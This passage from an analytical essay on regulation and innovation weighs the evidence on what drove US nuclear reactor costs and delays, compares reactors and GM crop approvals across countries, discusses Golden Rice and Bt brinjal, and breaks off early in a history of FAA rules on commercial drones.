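Interest rates are a confounder. Real rates were negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981, then rose sharply. Overnight costs exclude interest, so interest rates cannot directly explain their rise, but expensive borrowing did lead some utilities to slow or suspend construction. According to an official study that Cohen cites, financing was the main cause of 20 percent of construction delays. Reactors that took longer to build had to meet more new rules, so a delay caused by a shortage of money could also raise safety costs.

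Falling demand may explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors. After the oil embargo of 1973, people used much less electricity than utilities had forecast. In New York, opponents of the Nine Mile Point 2 reactor argued that energy conservation might make it unnecessary. The licensing board sided with the utility, which soon postponed construction by a year because demand was lower than expected. Across the country, utilities applied for 40 construction permits in 1974, nine in 1975 and only one in 1977. Applications nearly stopped before the Three Mile Island accident, and after permit reviews had shortened from their peak.

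Regulation may still have contributed to this collapse by making reactors more expensive. The Energy Information Administration noted that expensive reactors led to large increases in electricity prices, which could reduce demand. High reactor costs also made coal more attractive. But even under the old rules, utilities would probably have cancelled many reactors once they realised they needed less power.

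Management also affected costs. Utilities that managed construction themselves had overnight costs about 35 percent lower than those that hired an outside manager, and their costs fell relative to the others as they gained experience. Both groups faced the same federal rules, so regulation does not explain the gap. However, the utilities that managed their own projects may have been more capable to begin with.

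The Institute for Progress describes a 1980 study in which construction workers reported losing 11 hours a week because they lacked materials or tools. They lost another eight to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and almost six to redoing work. Rework is the loss most directly tied to changing rules. Some of the waiting may also have come from design changes, but much of it seems to have come from poor organisation. Canterbery similarly argues in *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform* that when builders have to tear out bad work, the managers may be more responsible for the delay than the NRC.

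Reactor designs were also changing. Utilities built larger reactors to save money, but according to the Energy Information Administration's analysis, the larger ones took so much longer to build that the savings disappeared. Differences between designs cannot fully explain the rise in costs, however. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the four standard designs that American utilities built most and found that costs rose within all of them. For three of the four, the first reactor was the cheapest.

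The timing makes it hard to attribute the rise in costs to a single event. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) dates the change from falling to rising costs to the late 1960s and 1970s, so in some countries or projects it began before the Calvert Cliffs ruling. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history of the period, a boom in reactor orders and the growth of environmentalism came at virtually the same time. Construction companies and regulators were trying to handle many more reactors just as the public began to demand stricter rules.

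The industry's haste also helps to explain why the rules kept changing. Golay and Saragossi (1978), in *Effects of environmental protection and public safety regulatory practices*, surveyed utilities, which had an interest in blaming the regulator, and found that redesign and repeated work ordered by the NRC caused half of construction delays, or 15 months on average. Golay and Saragossi thought the frequent changes followed inevitably from the way the industry had chosen to commercialise reactors, and they did not conclude that the NRC was inefficient.

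Some evidence supports their view. Utilities had ordered dozens of large reactors before they had much experience running them, and often began construction with unfinished designs. As the reactors came into use, regulators learned about dangers that the early rules had overlooked. One staff member told Cohen, "We know more about what can go wrong". In 1975, for example, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led to new fire protection rules. Even without a regulator, utilities would probably have had to make some of the changes regulators required after a fire or accident.

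Regulation delayed a typical reactor begun in the early 1970s by very roughly two to three years, if the utilities' figures are right. Utilities attributed about 15 months of construction time to changes the NRC required, and permit reviews took 11 to 25 months longer than in 1966. The true delay could be shorter, because utilities could prepare sites during the permit review and would have made some of the changes without an order. The estimate does not cover reactors that utilities cancelled. The rules of the 1970s cannot have delayed the first commercial reactors, since the first American plant began operating in 1957 and General Electric agreed in 1963 to build one without a government subsidy.

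### Whether longer reviews made reactors safer

Benson also tested whether reactors that regulators reviewed for longer were safer once running. Since 1984, operators of all American reactors have had to report certain problems, such as unplanned shutdowns and safety system failures, under the same criteria. Benson counted each month's reports at 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020 and compared reactors of similar age, allowing for differences such as size and ownership.

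Reactors with longer operating licence reviews filed fewer reports. A review 1 percent longer went with about 0.4 percent fewer reports a month. The average review became 3.9 times as long after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, which implies that the number of reports fell to

$$3.9^{-0.4} \approx 0.58$$

of what it would otherwise have been, a reduction of 42 percent.

Benson warns that this does not prove longer reviews caused the improvement. A careful utility might both spend longer preparing for its licence and run its reactor better. These reviews often lasted as long as construction, so their length might also reflect something else about the project. The result held when Benson allowed for overnight cost and the time taken to build and commission the reactor, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

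Neither the length of the construction permit review nor the number of documents a state filed was clearly connected with later safety. Benson doubts that state opposition made reactors safer, because states often objected that people living near a plant could not be evacuated, an objection that had little to do with the plant's design. If Benson is right, some of the delay brought no safety benefit detectable in these reports.

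The study could also have missed the most important benefits. The AEC required better emergency cooling for all reactors, so comparing one reactor with another cannot show how much safer the rule made them. And most of the reports concern minor problems. A typical reactor filed 97 percent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, so improvements after licensing mattered far more than any difference between short and long reviews.

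Ted Nordhaus, one of the three researchers who studied the effect of Three Mile Island on costs, argues that the later rules made little difference to a technology that was already very safe. In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, he points out that the two million people living near Three Mile Island received, on average, about a sixth of the radiation from a chest X-ray. But one accident that released little radiation is not enough to estimate how often a worse one would have happened under the old rules. Benson suggests studying more serious incidents, though there have been so few that researchers may learn little from their number about the effect of licensing.

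## The same reactors built under different regulators

American figures alone cannot show how much of the rise in reactor costs came from regulation. Two recent designs offer another test because companies have built each in more than one country. The EPR is French and German, and the AP1000 is from the American company Westinghouse.

### One design, several countries

The table shows the first reactor of each project. Construction time runs from first concrete to first electricity, so it leaves out earlier licensing.

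| Reactor | Design | Construction began | First power | Years | Cost compared with first budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | EPR | 2005 | 2022 | 17 | about 3 times |
| Flamanville 3, France | EPR | 2007 | 2024 | 17 | over 4 times |
| Taishan 1, China | EPR | 2009 | 2018 | 9 | 1.6 times |
| Hinkley Point C 1, Britain | EPR | 2018 | 2029–31 (forecast) | 11–13 | about 2 times (forecast) |
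| Sanmen 1, China | AP1000 | 2009 | 2018 | 9 | over 1.3 times |
| Vogtle 3, United States | AP1000 | 2013 | 2023 | 10 | about 2.5 times |

Most of the cost figures come from Heikkilä's *Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules* (2025), a master's thesis. China started building its EPR after Finland and France started theirs and finished first, but construction took nine years instead of the planned four and a half. The AP1000 took only about a year longer in the United States than in China. Both designs were new, and builders everywhere struggled with them. China has since completed other reactors in four to six years.

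Costs differed much more than construction times. Taishan cost about $3,220 per kilowatt, while Hinkley Point C may reach $17,300. To see how much safety rules contribute to such a gap, Heikkilä put both plants through a cost model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model takes American costs from the 1980s for each part of a reactor, updates them to 2023 prices and adjusts them for size. If construction went smoothly, Hinkley Point C would cost $7,300 per kilowatt and Taishan $2,300. Before adjusting for Chinese wages and prices, Taishan would cost $6,900. Physical differences between the plants explain only $400 of the model's $5,000 gap, and cheaper labour and materials explain the rest.

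Some of that $400 comes from regulation. British rules require an analogue control system as well as a digital one, which adds about $330 million across the two reactors. Other differences, such as longer tunnels for cooling water, may be due more to the site than to regulation.

The calculation probably understates the effect of regulation, because much of that effect comes from disrupting work. British rules reportedly required 7,000 design changes at Hinkley Point C, and the model includes only a few of them. When Heikkilä allowed for delays and mistakes, the estimate rose to $11,500 for Hinkley Point C but only $3,000 for Taishan. But Heikkilä had assumed that Taishan would have no supplier delays and no design changes to its reactor or buildings, so the model can't show whether China avoided these problems through its regulation, its suppliers or its greater experience.

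South Korea's reactors show more directly how European rules change a design. The APR1000 is a smaller relative of the APR1400, adapted for Europe. It has a second containment building around the first, and a "core catcher" to hold and cool the fuel if it melts through the reactor vessel. In Heikkilä's model, these two features add $227 million, about 5 percent of the plant's direct costs. The core catcher also delays work on the upper part of the containment building by ten months, although both designs take about five and a half years to build if nothing goes wrong.

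Moving the unmodified Korean design abroad had a larger effect on cost. Two APR1400s at Shin Kori in South Korea cost about $2,400 per kilowatt, and four at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates cost about $5,700. A Korean company led both projects. The Emirates had a different regulator, but they had also never built a reactor, and published costs do not always cover the same expenses.

Inexperience was a serious problem at Vogtle too. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that builders began with an incomplete design and had to train about 30,000 workers who were new to nuclear construction. Suppliers had not made nuclear-grade parts for years, and at times 40 to 80 percent of components failed their tests. Federal quality rules then required workers to document each failure and usually to correct it before continuing. The rules made every mistake more expensive, but an experienced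 workforce would have made fewer mistakes. Regulation may also have contributed to the inexperience, if it helped end American reactor building.

### What goes with faster building

A handful of projects is too few to separate all these causes, so other researchers have compared reactors worldwide. *The effect of economic growth, oil prices* (Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues, 2016) covers reactors begun between 1950 and 2013. Construction was faster in richer countries, when the economy grew quickly over the next five years, and when oil was expensive. Some standardised models were also built faster than others. The median construction time in Asia was only 56 months.

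Csereklyei and colleagues suggest that builders hurry when they expect to sell the electricity at a good price. This fits the American record, in which some utilities slowed construction once demand fell short of their forecasts. It also means that comparing fast Asian construction with slow Western construction will exaggerate the effect of regulation unless the comparison allows for economic growth.

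In *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022), Benson, who also studied American licensing, tested whether reactors take longer to build in countries where local and regional governments have more power. Local governments have more reason than national ones to object to a reactor, because its risks fall mainly on the people nearby while its benefits spread across the country. Among reactors with similar technical features, an increase of one standard deviation in local and regional power was associated with about 9.5 percent longer construction time, or eight months for a typical large reactor.

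The association disappeared when Benson compared only reactors of the same model. Differences in safety equipment that the data did not record may have caused the association. But many models exist in only one country or a few similar ones, so the same-model comparison had little variation between countries to measure and could have missed a real effect. Benson's *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) gives the political explanation some support. It found that nuclear plants in the United States cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not.

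Benson also found that Japan, South Korea, China and Taiwan built reactors much faster than the reactors' size and design would predict, so choosing reactors that were easier to build does not fully explain their speed.

### Reactor building after Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. Safety rules may speed up a technology by preventing a public backlash, and Chernobyl should show how large such a backlash can be.

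Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared the yearly change in the number of working reactors in 34 countries before and after the Chernobyl accident. On average, each country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year after the accident. Democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, added 0.7 fewer a year, while other countries showed no clear change. After allowing for each country's long-term trend, they found that democracies added 1.0 fewer a year and other countries 0.3 fewer.

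Makarin and colleagues argue that fossil fuel interests took advantage of public fear. American fossil fuel companies increased their political donations by about 40 percent relative to other companies in the 1986 election cycle. After the Chernobyl accident, members of Congress who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving more speeches against it. This is good evidence that the accident changed the politics of nuclear power, but it does not connect the lobbying to particular rules or cancelled reactors.

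The timing makes it hard to blame Chernobyl for the sudden fall in reactor openings after 1986. Reactors that opened in 1988 had usually been under construction since the 1970s or early 1980s, so the fall partly reflects much older decisions. American utilities had almost stopped applying for permits by 1977, so American openings would have largely stopped around 1990 anyway. Oil prices also collapsed in 1986. Csereklyei and colleagues found that expensive oil was associated with faster construction, so cheap oil is an obvious confounder.

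Researchers also disagree about whether Chernobyl slowed work on reactors already under construction. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributed the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Benson reports that Csereklyei and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of either Chernobyl or Three Mile Island on construction time, but Benson's own analysis found that accidents mattered.

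### Delayed or built elsewhere

Several countries kept building after American utilities stopped ordering reactors. France had 43 reactors by 1985. One state utility ordered them from one supplier, whereas about 20 American engineering firms customised the designs of four suppliers. A study that Benson reviews concluded that standardisation helped France limit the rise in costs and delays. But *Factors influencing the construction duration and cost of nuclear power plants* (Radović, 2009) found that each new class of French reactor was larger, had a changed design and brought overruns.

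South Korea later exported its reactors to the Emirates and now has a contract to supply them to the Czech Republic. China ran both the European-designed EPR and the American-designed AP1000 before any other country did, although two European countries had started building the EPR earlier.

But reactors built in China did not replace those that America cancelled. A patient can travel abroad for a new treatment, and a company can sell the same stent in another country, but a Chinese power station cannot supply Ohio. China built reactors to meet its own demand and would probably have wanted them whatever American regulators did. The world had 363 working reactors in 1985 and has had only about 440 in recent years. So the slowdown in the West reduced the use of nuclear power worldwide. Safety rules are one possible cause of that slowdown, along with weak demand, cheap fossil fuels and public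 fear.

### What slower building may have cost

Burning coal, oil and gas pollutes the air, so people may have died because countries built fewer reactors. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl cost 318 million years of life. They first calculated the number of missing reactors by multiplying the yearly fall per country by 34 countries and 38 years:

$$0.301 \times 34 \times 38 \approx 389$$

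They then used satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020 to estimate how much cleaner the air became in the nearest city after a nuclear plant opened. Outside China, haze fell by nearly a fifth. They converted this into a gain of 816,058 years of life per plant and multiplied it by 389.

The multiplication applies the gain for a whole plant, which often has several reactors, to each of the 389 reactors. If the average plant has two reactors, the total falls by half, to about 159 million years. The calculation also counts the same benefit for a reactor that would have opened in 2020 as for one that would have opened in 1987, although the later one would have had far less time to reduce air pollution.

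An even larger assumption is that countries would have kept adding reactors at the old pace for 38 years. France, for example, already got most of its electricity from nuclear power by the late 1980s and had less need for more. But two other versions of the same regression give a yearly fall of 0.6 to 0.7 reactors per country, which would double the total. The benefit also depends on what the missing reactors would have replaced, because replacing a coal plant saves many more lives than replacing a gas plant.

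Makarin and colleagues warn against taking their figure literally, and they do not subtract the harm that accidents at the extra reactors might have caused. They point out that slower building also made nuclear power less safe, because democracies kept older reactors running. Even a correct total would include the harm from everything that slowed nuclear power after 1986, so it would be wrong to blame all of it on safety regulation.

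They also cite a study of Germany, which closed about half its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The study estimated the social cost at three to eight billion euros a year, mainly from air pollution. That estimate is easier to trust because the reactors existed and researchers could see which power stations replaced them, but it measures the cost of closing reactors early, not the cost of building them late.

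### American permits since 2024

The United States has recently tried to speed up licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 capped some NRC fees. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to set clearer limits on the design changes it can demand during construction. Pielke notes that Congress has not made those limits law, so a later president could abandon them. Sixteen states also restrict new reactors.

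The NRC (2026) reports that it issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026. The first went to TerraPower, for a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. In September the Tennessee Valley Authority received one for a small reactor at Clinch River after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). In November the chemical company Dow received one for four small reactors at Long Mott, Texas, after about 18 months.

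These reviews took about as long as those of the late 1960s, and less time than those of the early 1970s. Pielke reports that recent reviews averaged six years, but those were for a combined licence that also allowed the owner to run the reactor. Dow will need a separate operating licence, so the total time saved is not yet known.

Shorter reviews should save some money. Pielke estimates that each extra year of review adds $315 per kilowatt to a large plant, about 2 percent of what Vogtle cost. Even that is probably too high, because it includes a year's interest on the plant's entire cost, even though construction has not begun.

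None of the three projects is close to producing power. Bechtel, the main contractor at Kemmerer, left in September 2026 after failing to agree on terms with TerraPower for the next phase of construction. TerraPower had not named a replacement by mid-October (Meadows, *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo*, 2026). TerraPower still expects to start the reactor in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026).

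Dow has not decided whether to build. *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the company expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and, if it goes ahead, to start the reactors in the early 2030s. Regulation may still contribute to its hesitation, since a company may be reluctant to spend billions before it has an operating licence. But Dow also says it will judge the project on whether it is competitive and affordable.

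The Tennessee Valley Authority has set no construction date either and is still negotiating with its partners over who will pay. The first reactor of the design it chose is already under construction at Darlington in Canada.

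## Genetically modified crops: Europe, the United States and developing countries

Crop regulators are easier to compare than nuclear regulators, because a company can sell the same maize seed to farmers in Iowa and in Spain, while each reactor is a huge project with its own site and workforce. A genetically modified (GM) crop carries genes that scientists inserted using the gene-splicing methods that biologists paused in 1974. Most GM crops either survive a weedkiller or make a protein that kills certain insects. The insect-resistant ones are called Bt crops, after *Bacillus thuringiensis*, the bacterium that the gene comes from.

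By the mid-2010s, more than 90 percent of the maize, soybeans and cotton on American farms was GM. The European Union (EU) grew only one GM crop, a Bt maize, mostly in Spain.

### Two systems of approval

In 1986, the United States chose to regulate GM crops through existing agencies. The Department of Agriculture leads, with help from the Environmental Protection Agency and the FDA. Under a 1992 update, the agencies were to look at a product's characteristics rather than the process used to make it, according to the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that supports biotechnology. In practice, the process still matters, because the developer of a GM crop needs the Department of Agriculture's permission for field trials and must then petition for "non-regulated status" before selling any seed.

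European law on GM crops is based on the precautionary principle, which lets governments restrict a product before anyone has proved it harmful. Kenneally and O'Farrell (2025) describe the EU as much stricter than the United States and inclined to disallow GM products when in doubt. An application goes first to the authorities of one member country, then to the European Food Safety Authority for a risk assessment, and finally to a committee of member governments. If the governments can't reach a large enough majority either way, the European Commission may approve the crop itself.

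From 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops. Enough governments refused to approve any until the rules were stricter, though no law ordered the halt. A 2015 law let each member country ban its farmers from growing an approved crop, and more than half of the members soon used it.

The halt could have delayed any European approval by at most about six years. When it began, Americans were already growing GM crops and the EU had already approved Bt maize, so it did not delay the first GM crops, either worldwide or in Europe.

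### How long approval took

*Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops*, by Smart, Blum and Wesseler, collects the dates of GM crop approvals up to the end of 2015. The table shows the average number of months each stage took. The averages don't add up exactly to the totals because some dates were missing.

| Applications | Field trials | National authority | Safety review | Political decision | Total |
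|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1988–1997 | 36 | – | 7 | – | 43 |
| United States, 1998–2015 | 53 | – | 29 | – | 81 |
| EU, 1996–2015 | – | 9 | 31 | 20 | 58 |

The European and American totals after 1998 measure different things, so Europe's shorter times don't necessarily mean it was faster. American applicants wanted to grow their crops, so their totals include years of field trials. In Europe, 97 percent of applications were for food, animal feed or industrial use, and the applicants could rely on trials done elsewhere.

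A fairer comparison uses 26 crops that went through both systems. The safety review took an average of 23 months in the United States and 33 in Europe. Europe was only ten months slower at this stage, although it reviewed each crop second and could draw on evidence from the American application. The political decision then took more time.

The American slowdown is more surprising because the 1986 framework was still in force. Crops that entered the system in 1998 or later took about three years longer than earlier ones, even after Smart and colleagues allowed for the type of crop and trait. They point to several controversies around that time, including the European halt and the StarLink affair, in which a GM maize approved only for animals turned up in human food. An inquiry by the Department of Agriculture found instead that the process slowed because its staff had too many other priorities.

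The true slowdown may have been larger, because the data leave out crops that were still in field trials at the end of 2015. The same problem affects the finding that European approvals became faster. The data could include a 2012 application only if the EU approved it within about four years, but could include a 1996 application that took more than thirteen.

Smart and colleagues cite a 2007 estimate that the tests and paperwork needed to approve a new insect-resistant or herbicide-tolerant maize cost between $6 million and $15 million. The official review may be a small part of the time a developer spends on safety. In the Philippines, standard reviews take 35 to 40 working days, but a former public health dean put the whole safety assessment at 10 to 14 years, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), a report by ISAAA, which promotes GM crops.

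### Trials and research outside Europe

Much of the testing behind European approvals took place outside Europe. The EU required European field trials only for crops that farmers would grow there, and Smart and colleagues found only two applications for such crops. Foreign companies, mostly American, submitted 68 percent of all applications. Protesters also sometimes destroyed European trials, which gave developers a reason unrelated to the law to test elsewhere.

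BASF, a German chemical firm, was the best-known company to move. It applied to Sweden's regulator in August 1996 for approval of a GM potato and waited 13 years for an answer. In January 2012 it announced it would move its plant science division to the United States. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, blames European delays for the move and says the EU lost several hundred jobs as a result.

BASF relocated its research, but the rules may not have been the only cause. By 2012 most of the farmers who might buy its GM seeds were in the Americas, and a company has good reasons to do research near its customers. The move also isn't evidence that the world lost any research, because the division continued in another country.

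### Whether consumers or the law kept GM crops out of Europe

European shoppers' dislike of GM food helped cause the halt. Monsanto, the American company that led the industry, had introduced GM food to Europe between 1996 and 1998, while people were still alarmed about mad cow disease. Stone and Glover (2016), in *Disembedding grain*, call the launch disastrous.

European shops sell little GM food, probably mainly because consumers refuse to buy it. The EU has approved dozens of GM crops for sale as food, but the products must carry a label and few supermarkets want to stock them. Meat and milk from animals that ate GM feed need no such label, so shoppers can't tell the difference, and European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya.

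The law had more effect on what farmers grew. Farmers who sell Bt maize as animal feed don't have to persuade shoppers to buy it, and Spanish farmers have grown it since 1998. French farmers planted more than 20,000 hectares in 2007, and France banned the crop the next year. Without national bans, European farmers would probably have grown considerably more Bt maize, at least in regions where the insects it kills are a serious pest. But governments banned it largely because voters disliked it, so part of the law's effect came from public opinion.

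Gene editing has reopened the argument over GM rules. It changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the GM rules. In 2023 the Commission proposed to exempt those whose changes could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments provisionally agreed on such a law in December 2025.

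England, which is outside the EU, had already loosened its rules. *Court papers reveal Defra’s secret bid*, an article by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, reported in November 2026 that a court had found the English regulations had been made unlawfully. Within weeks the government decided to keep its policy of not requiring labels. A company that wants to sell gene-edited seed in England now faces permissive rules that may not last, and this uncertainty could make it hesitate as much as strict rules would.

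### The crops that companies stopped developing

Most GM crops benefit farmers but offer little to the people who eat them. About half of the crops in the American data tolerated a herbicide, and a third resisted insects. Maize, soybeans and cotton made up two-thirds of the total.

In the 1990s, companies were also working on crops with "product quality" traits, such as better nutrition or longer shelf life. Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett found that the rapid growth in these projects ended around 1998. In UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*, Zilberman links the decline mainly to Europe's halt and its effect on regulators elsewhere. Those regulators were mostly worried about pest-control crops, but their response may have slowed product-quality crops too.

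This may be because a fixed cost of approval pushes companies towards a few big crops, even if the regulator treats every crop alike. A company can easily recover $10 million from a maize trait that farmers plant on millions of hectares, but not from a better lettuce.

However, the study relies mostly on timing, and a biotechnology industry group paid for part of it. Quality traits also had other problems. The first GM food on sale, the Flavr Savr tomato, was a quality product designed to ripen slowly, and it had failed commercially before Europe stopped approving crops. Shoppers who refuse GM food are unlikely to buy a healthier GM version, so their refusal could have ended many of the same projects even if the rules had not changed.

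Regulation may have had a similar effect on which companies survived, since small firms struggled to afford approval. *Transgenic Seed Platforms* (Moss, 2009) describes how many independent American seed companies gradually disappeared. But this happened under the looser of the two regulatory systems, and Moss attributes the industry's concentration largely to Monsanto. Patents on important genes gave large companies an advantage they would have had under any safety rules.

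### Golden Rice, from the laboratory to the courts

Golden Rice is the most famous quality crop, and it came from publicly minded research rather than a seed company. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. Scientists added two genes that restart production in the grain, which turns it yellow.

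Researchers had a prototype of Golden Rice in 1999 and hoped that farmers would have seed by 2002. They still had a great deal of breeding to do, though patent problems did not delay the work. The grain contained little beta-carotene at first, and the amount has ranged from 1.6 to 35 micrograms per gram across all versions.

The seeds that reached the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines in January 2001 were also a type grown commercially in the United States, so breeders had to cross the new trait into Asian varieties over many generations. By 2003 they had crossed it into IR-64, a standard Asian variety, and researchers harvested the first field-grown crop in 2004.

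Genetic engineers can't fully control where new DNA lands in a plant. They call each successful insertion an "event", and some events harm the plant. By 2008 IRRI was running trials of nine events. From 2011 to 2013 it concentrated on the most promising one, but the plants produced less grain than ordinary rice. Stone and Glover reported in 2016 that the best varieties still produced less grain and would not be ready for at least several years.

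Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States later cleared Golden Rice, according to ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice*. The Philippines permitted commercial planting in July 2021. In October 2022 opponents led by MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, asked the Supreme Court to stop the planting. Bautista's *CA stops GMO production* reports that the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024 because there was no "full scientific certainty" about the crop's effects.

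PhilRice, the government institute that runs the project, appealed to the Supreme Court later that year. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) mentions Supreme Court rulings that exposed flaws in the country's biosafety rules, but does not say whether farmers may plant Golden Rice again. In April 2026 the Philippines approved a different GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, and MASIPAG wants the government to suspend that one too.

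The court ruling is a clear case of legal delay, since farmers had a permit and lost it. Regulation's share of the 22 years between the prototype and the permit is harder to determine. Breeders still had no satisfactory variety in 2016, so the wait for approval once the rice was ready can have lasted at most about five years.

Regulation may also have slowed breeding. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, point out that regulators approve one event at a time. Breeders therefore pick a single event and cross it into every local variety, instead of inserting the genes directly into many varieties and keeping the best plants. Testing more candidates side by side would have improved the chances of finding a good one early, but the rules made this very expensive. The argument is reasonable, although IRRI tested nine events in 2008. Wesseler and Zilberman do not estimate how many years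 looser rules would have saved.

### What the delay may have cost

The most widely quoted estimate of the harm comes from *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014), which calculated that India lost 1.4 million years of healthy life because it did not introduce Golden Rice between 2002 and 2012. The figure includes years lost to blindness and illness as well as to early death.

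They started from an earlier study of India and used its pessimistic case, in which the rice would prevent roughly 9 percent of the harm from vitamin A deficiency. If India had introduced the rice in 2002, the benefits over all future years would have been worth 5.57 million healthy years, counting later years for about 3 percent less each year. Starting ten years later reduces the value of all those benefits, and the difference is the loss:

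$$5.57 \text{ million} \times \left(1 - e^{-0.02955 \times 10}\right) \approx 1.42 \text{ million}$$

The main objection is to the 2002 starting date. In *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Stone and Glover call the idea that the rice was basically ready by then "silly". They note that as late as 2017, IRRI said it still had to breed suitable varieties and show that the rice improved people's health. Wesseler and Zilberman reply that experienced breeders had expected the rice to be ready in 2002 and that regulation caused the delay. But the breeders were wrong partly because the breeding proved difficult. If regulation caused three of the ten years of delay, the formula gives a loss of about 470,000 healthy years instead of 1.4 million.

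The estimate also assumes that vitamin A deficiency would continue indefinitely. In the Philippines, the share of children affected fell from 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008 without Golden Rice, after the government required food companies to add vitamin A to common ingredients. Wesseler and Zilberman chose India because they expected the problem to last longer there, and they argue that the alternatives cost more.

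Nobody could be sure how well the rice would work in poor households either. A trial in China found that children absorbed its beta-carotene well, but those children ate balanced meals with plenty of fat, which the body needs to absorb vitamin A. (The journal later retracted the paper over problems with ethical approval.) Beta-carotene can also break down during storage. The pessimistic case allows for some of this, but it still assumes that farmers would grow the rice. After surveying and interviewing more than 115 Filipino rice farmers, Stone and Glover concluded that the rice's supporters had been too confident that farmers would grow it.

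Wesseler and Zilberman also tried to put a price on the influence of the rice's opponents. In their model, a government fears that Golden Rice will have some large, irreversible cost, but can wait to find out whether the fear is justified. It will wait if the feared cost is higher than

$$G^* = \text{net benefit} \times \frac{\mu + (1-q)h}{\mu + h}$$

*μ* is the discount rate of 2.955 percent, *q* is the chance that the fear is unfounded, and *h* is the chance per year of finding out whether it is. They set *q* at 50 percent and *h* at 0.1, so the average wait is ten years. With a net benefit of $2.76 billion, the threshold is about $1.7 billion. Because India waited, they conclude that its government feared a cost at least that high, and they attribute the fear to the opposition.

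The conclusion holds only if India had a suitable rice variety to approve. If breeders had none, the rice would have stayed out of Indian fields whatever the government feared. The model can estimate how large a fear would justify waiting, but this doesn't establish that fear caused the delay.

Stone and Glover found little evidence that activists were to blame for the delay (Washington University in St. Louis, 2016). The poor yields support that finding for the period up to 2016. Since 2024, however, the opponents' lawsuit has had a direct effect, because the rice lost its permit as a result.

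### Bt brinjal in India, Bangladesh and the Philippines

Bt brinjal, an aubergine that resists a common caterpillar, is a simpler case because its developers had seed ready. The Indian company Mahyco developed it using a gene from Monsanto. An Indian government committee cleared it in 2009, but in February 2010 the environment minister suspended its release. Bangladesh approved it in 2013, and farmers there planted it the next year.

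If Indian farmers would otherwise have started in 2010, the suspension delayed the first commercial planting anywhere by about four years. In India the delay has no end date. The first planting took place in a neighbouring country instead, just as stents went on sale in Europe before America, but Indian farmers and shoppers gained nothing from it. In the Philippines, the court that revoked the permit for Golden Rice also revoked the one for Bt aubergine, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*.

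India and the Philippines both accepted some GM crops. In 2002, India approved Bt cotton, which most of its cotton farmers now grow, and the Philippines approved Bt maize, mainly for animal feed. ISAAA describes a survey of four Philippine provinces in which farms that adopted Bt maize became about 30 percent more productive. But the seed was twice the usual price, and farmers who could afford it may have been more productive anyway. In both countries, as in Europe, GM crops met much less resistance as fibre or animal feed than as food for people.

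## Commercial drones: flights before and after permission

Breeders were still struggling to produce a good Golden Rice plant when its supporters began blaming regulators. Small drones, by contrast, worked well for years before most American businesses could lawfully use them. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, which someone on the ground flies by remote control or programs in advance. In 2013 an American could fly one over a friend's house for fun, but under official policy an estate agent could not do the same to photograph the house for sale. (Self-driving cars are closer to the opposite case, since permission often came before the technology was ready.)

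### From a ban to a general rule

Since 1981, American hobbyists had flown model aircraft under voluntary advice from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and some businesses had relied on the same advice. In February 2007, the FAA announced in *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* that businesses could not rely on it. A business needed an airworthiness certificate for its drone, and the only kind the FAA was issuing did not allow flights for payment. This amounted to a ban, with rare exceptions such as Boeing's ScanEagle, which according to FedScoop was the first drone the FAA certified for commercial flights beyond the pilot's sight.

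In the 2007 notice, the FAA also promised to study a new category for small, slow drones that stayed within the pilot's sight. The general rule for such drones took another nine and a half years. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to write it, and let the agency exempt low-risk operators in the meantime. The FAA granted the first six exemptions, all for film and television work, on 25 September 2014.

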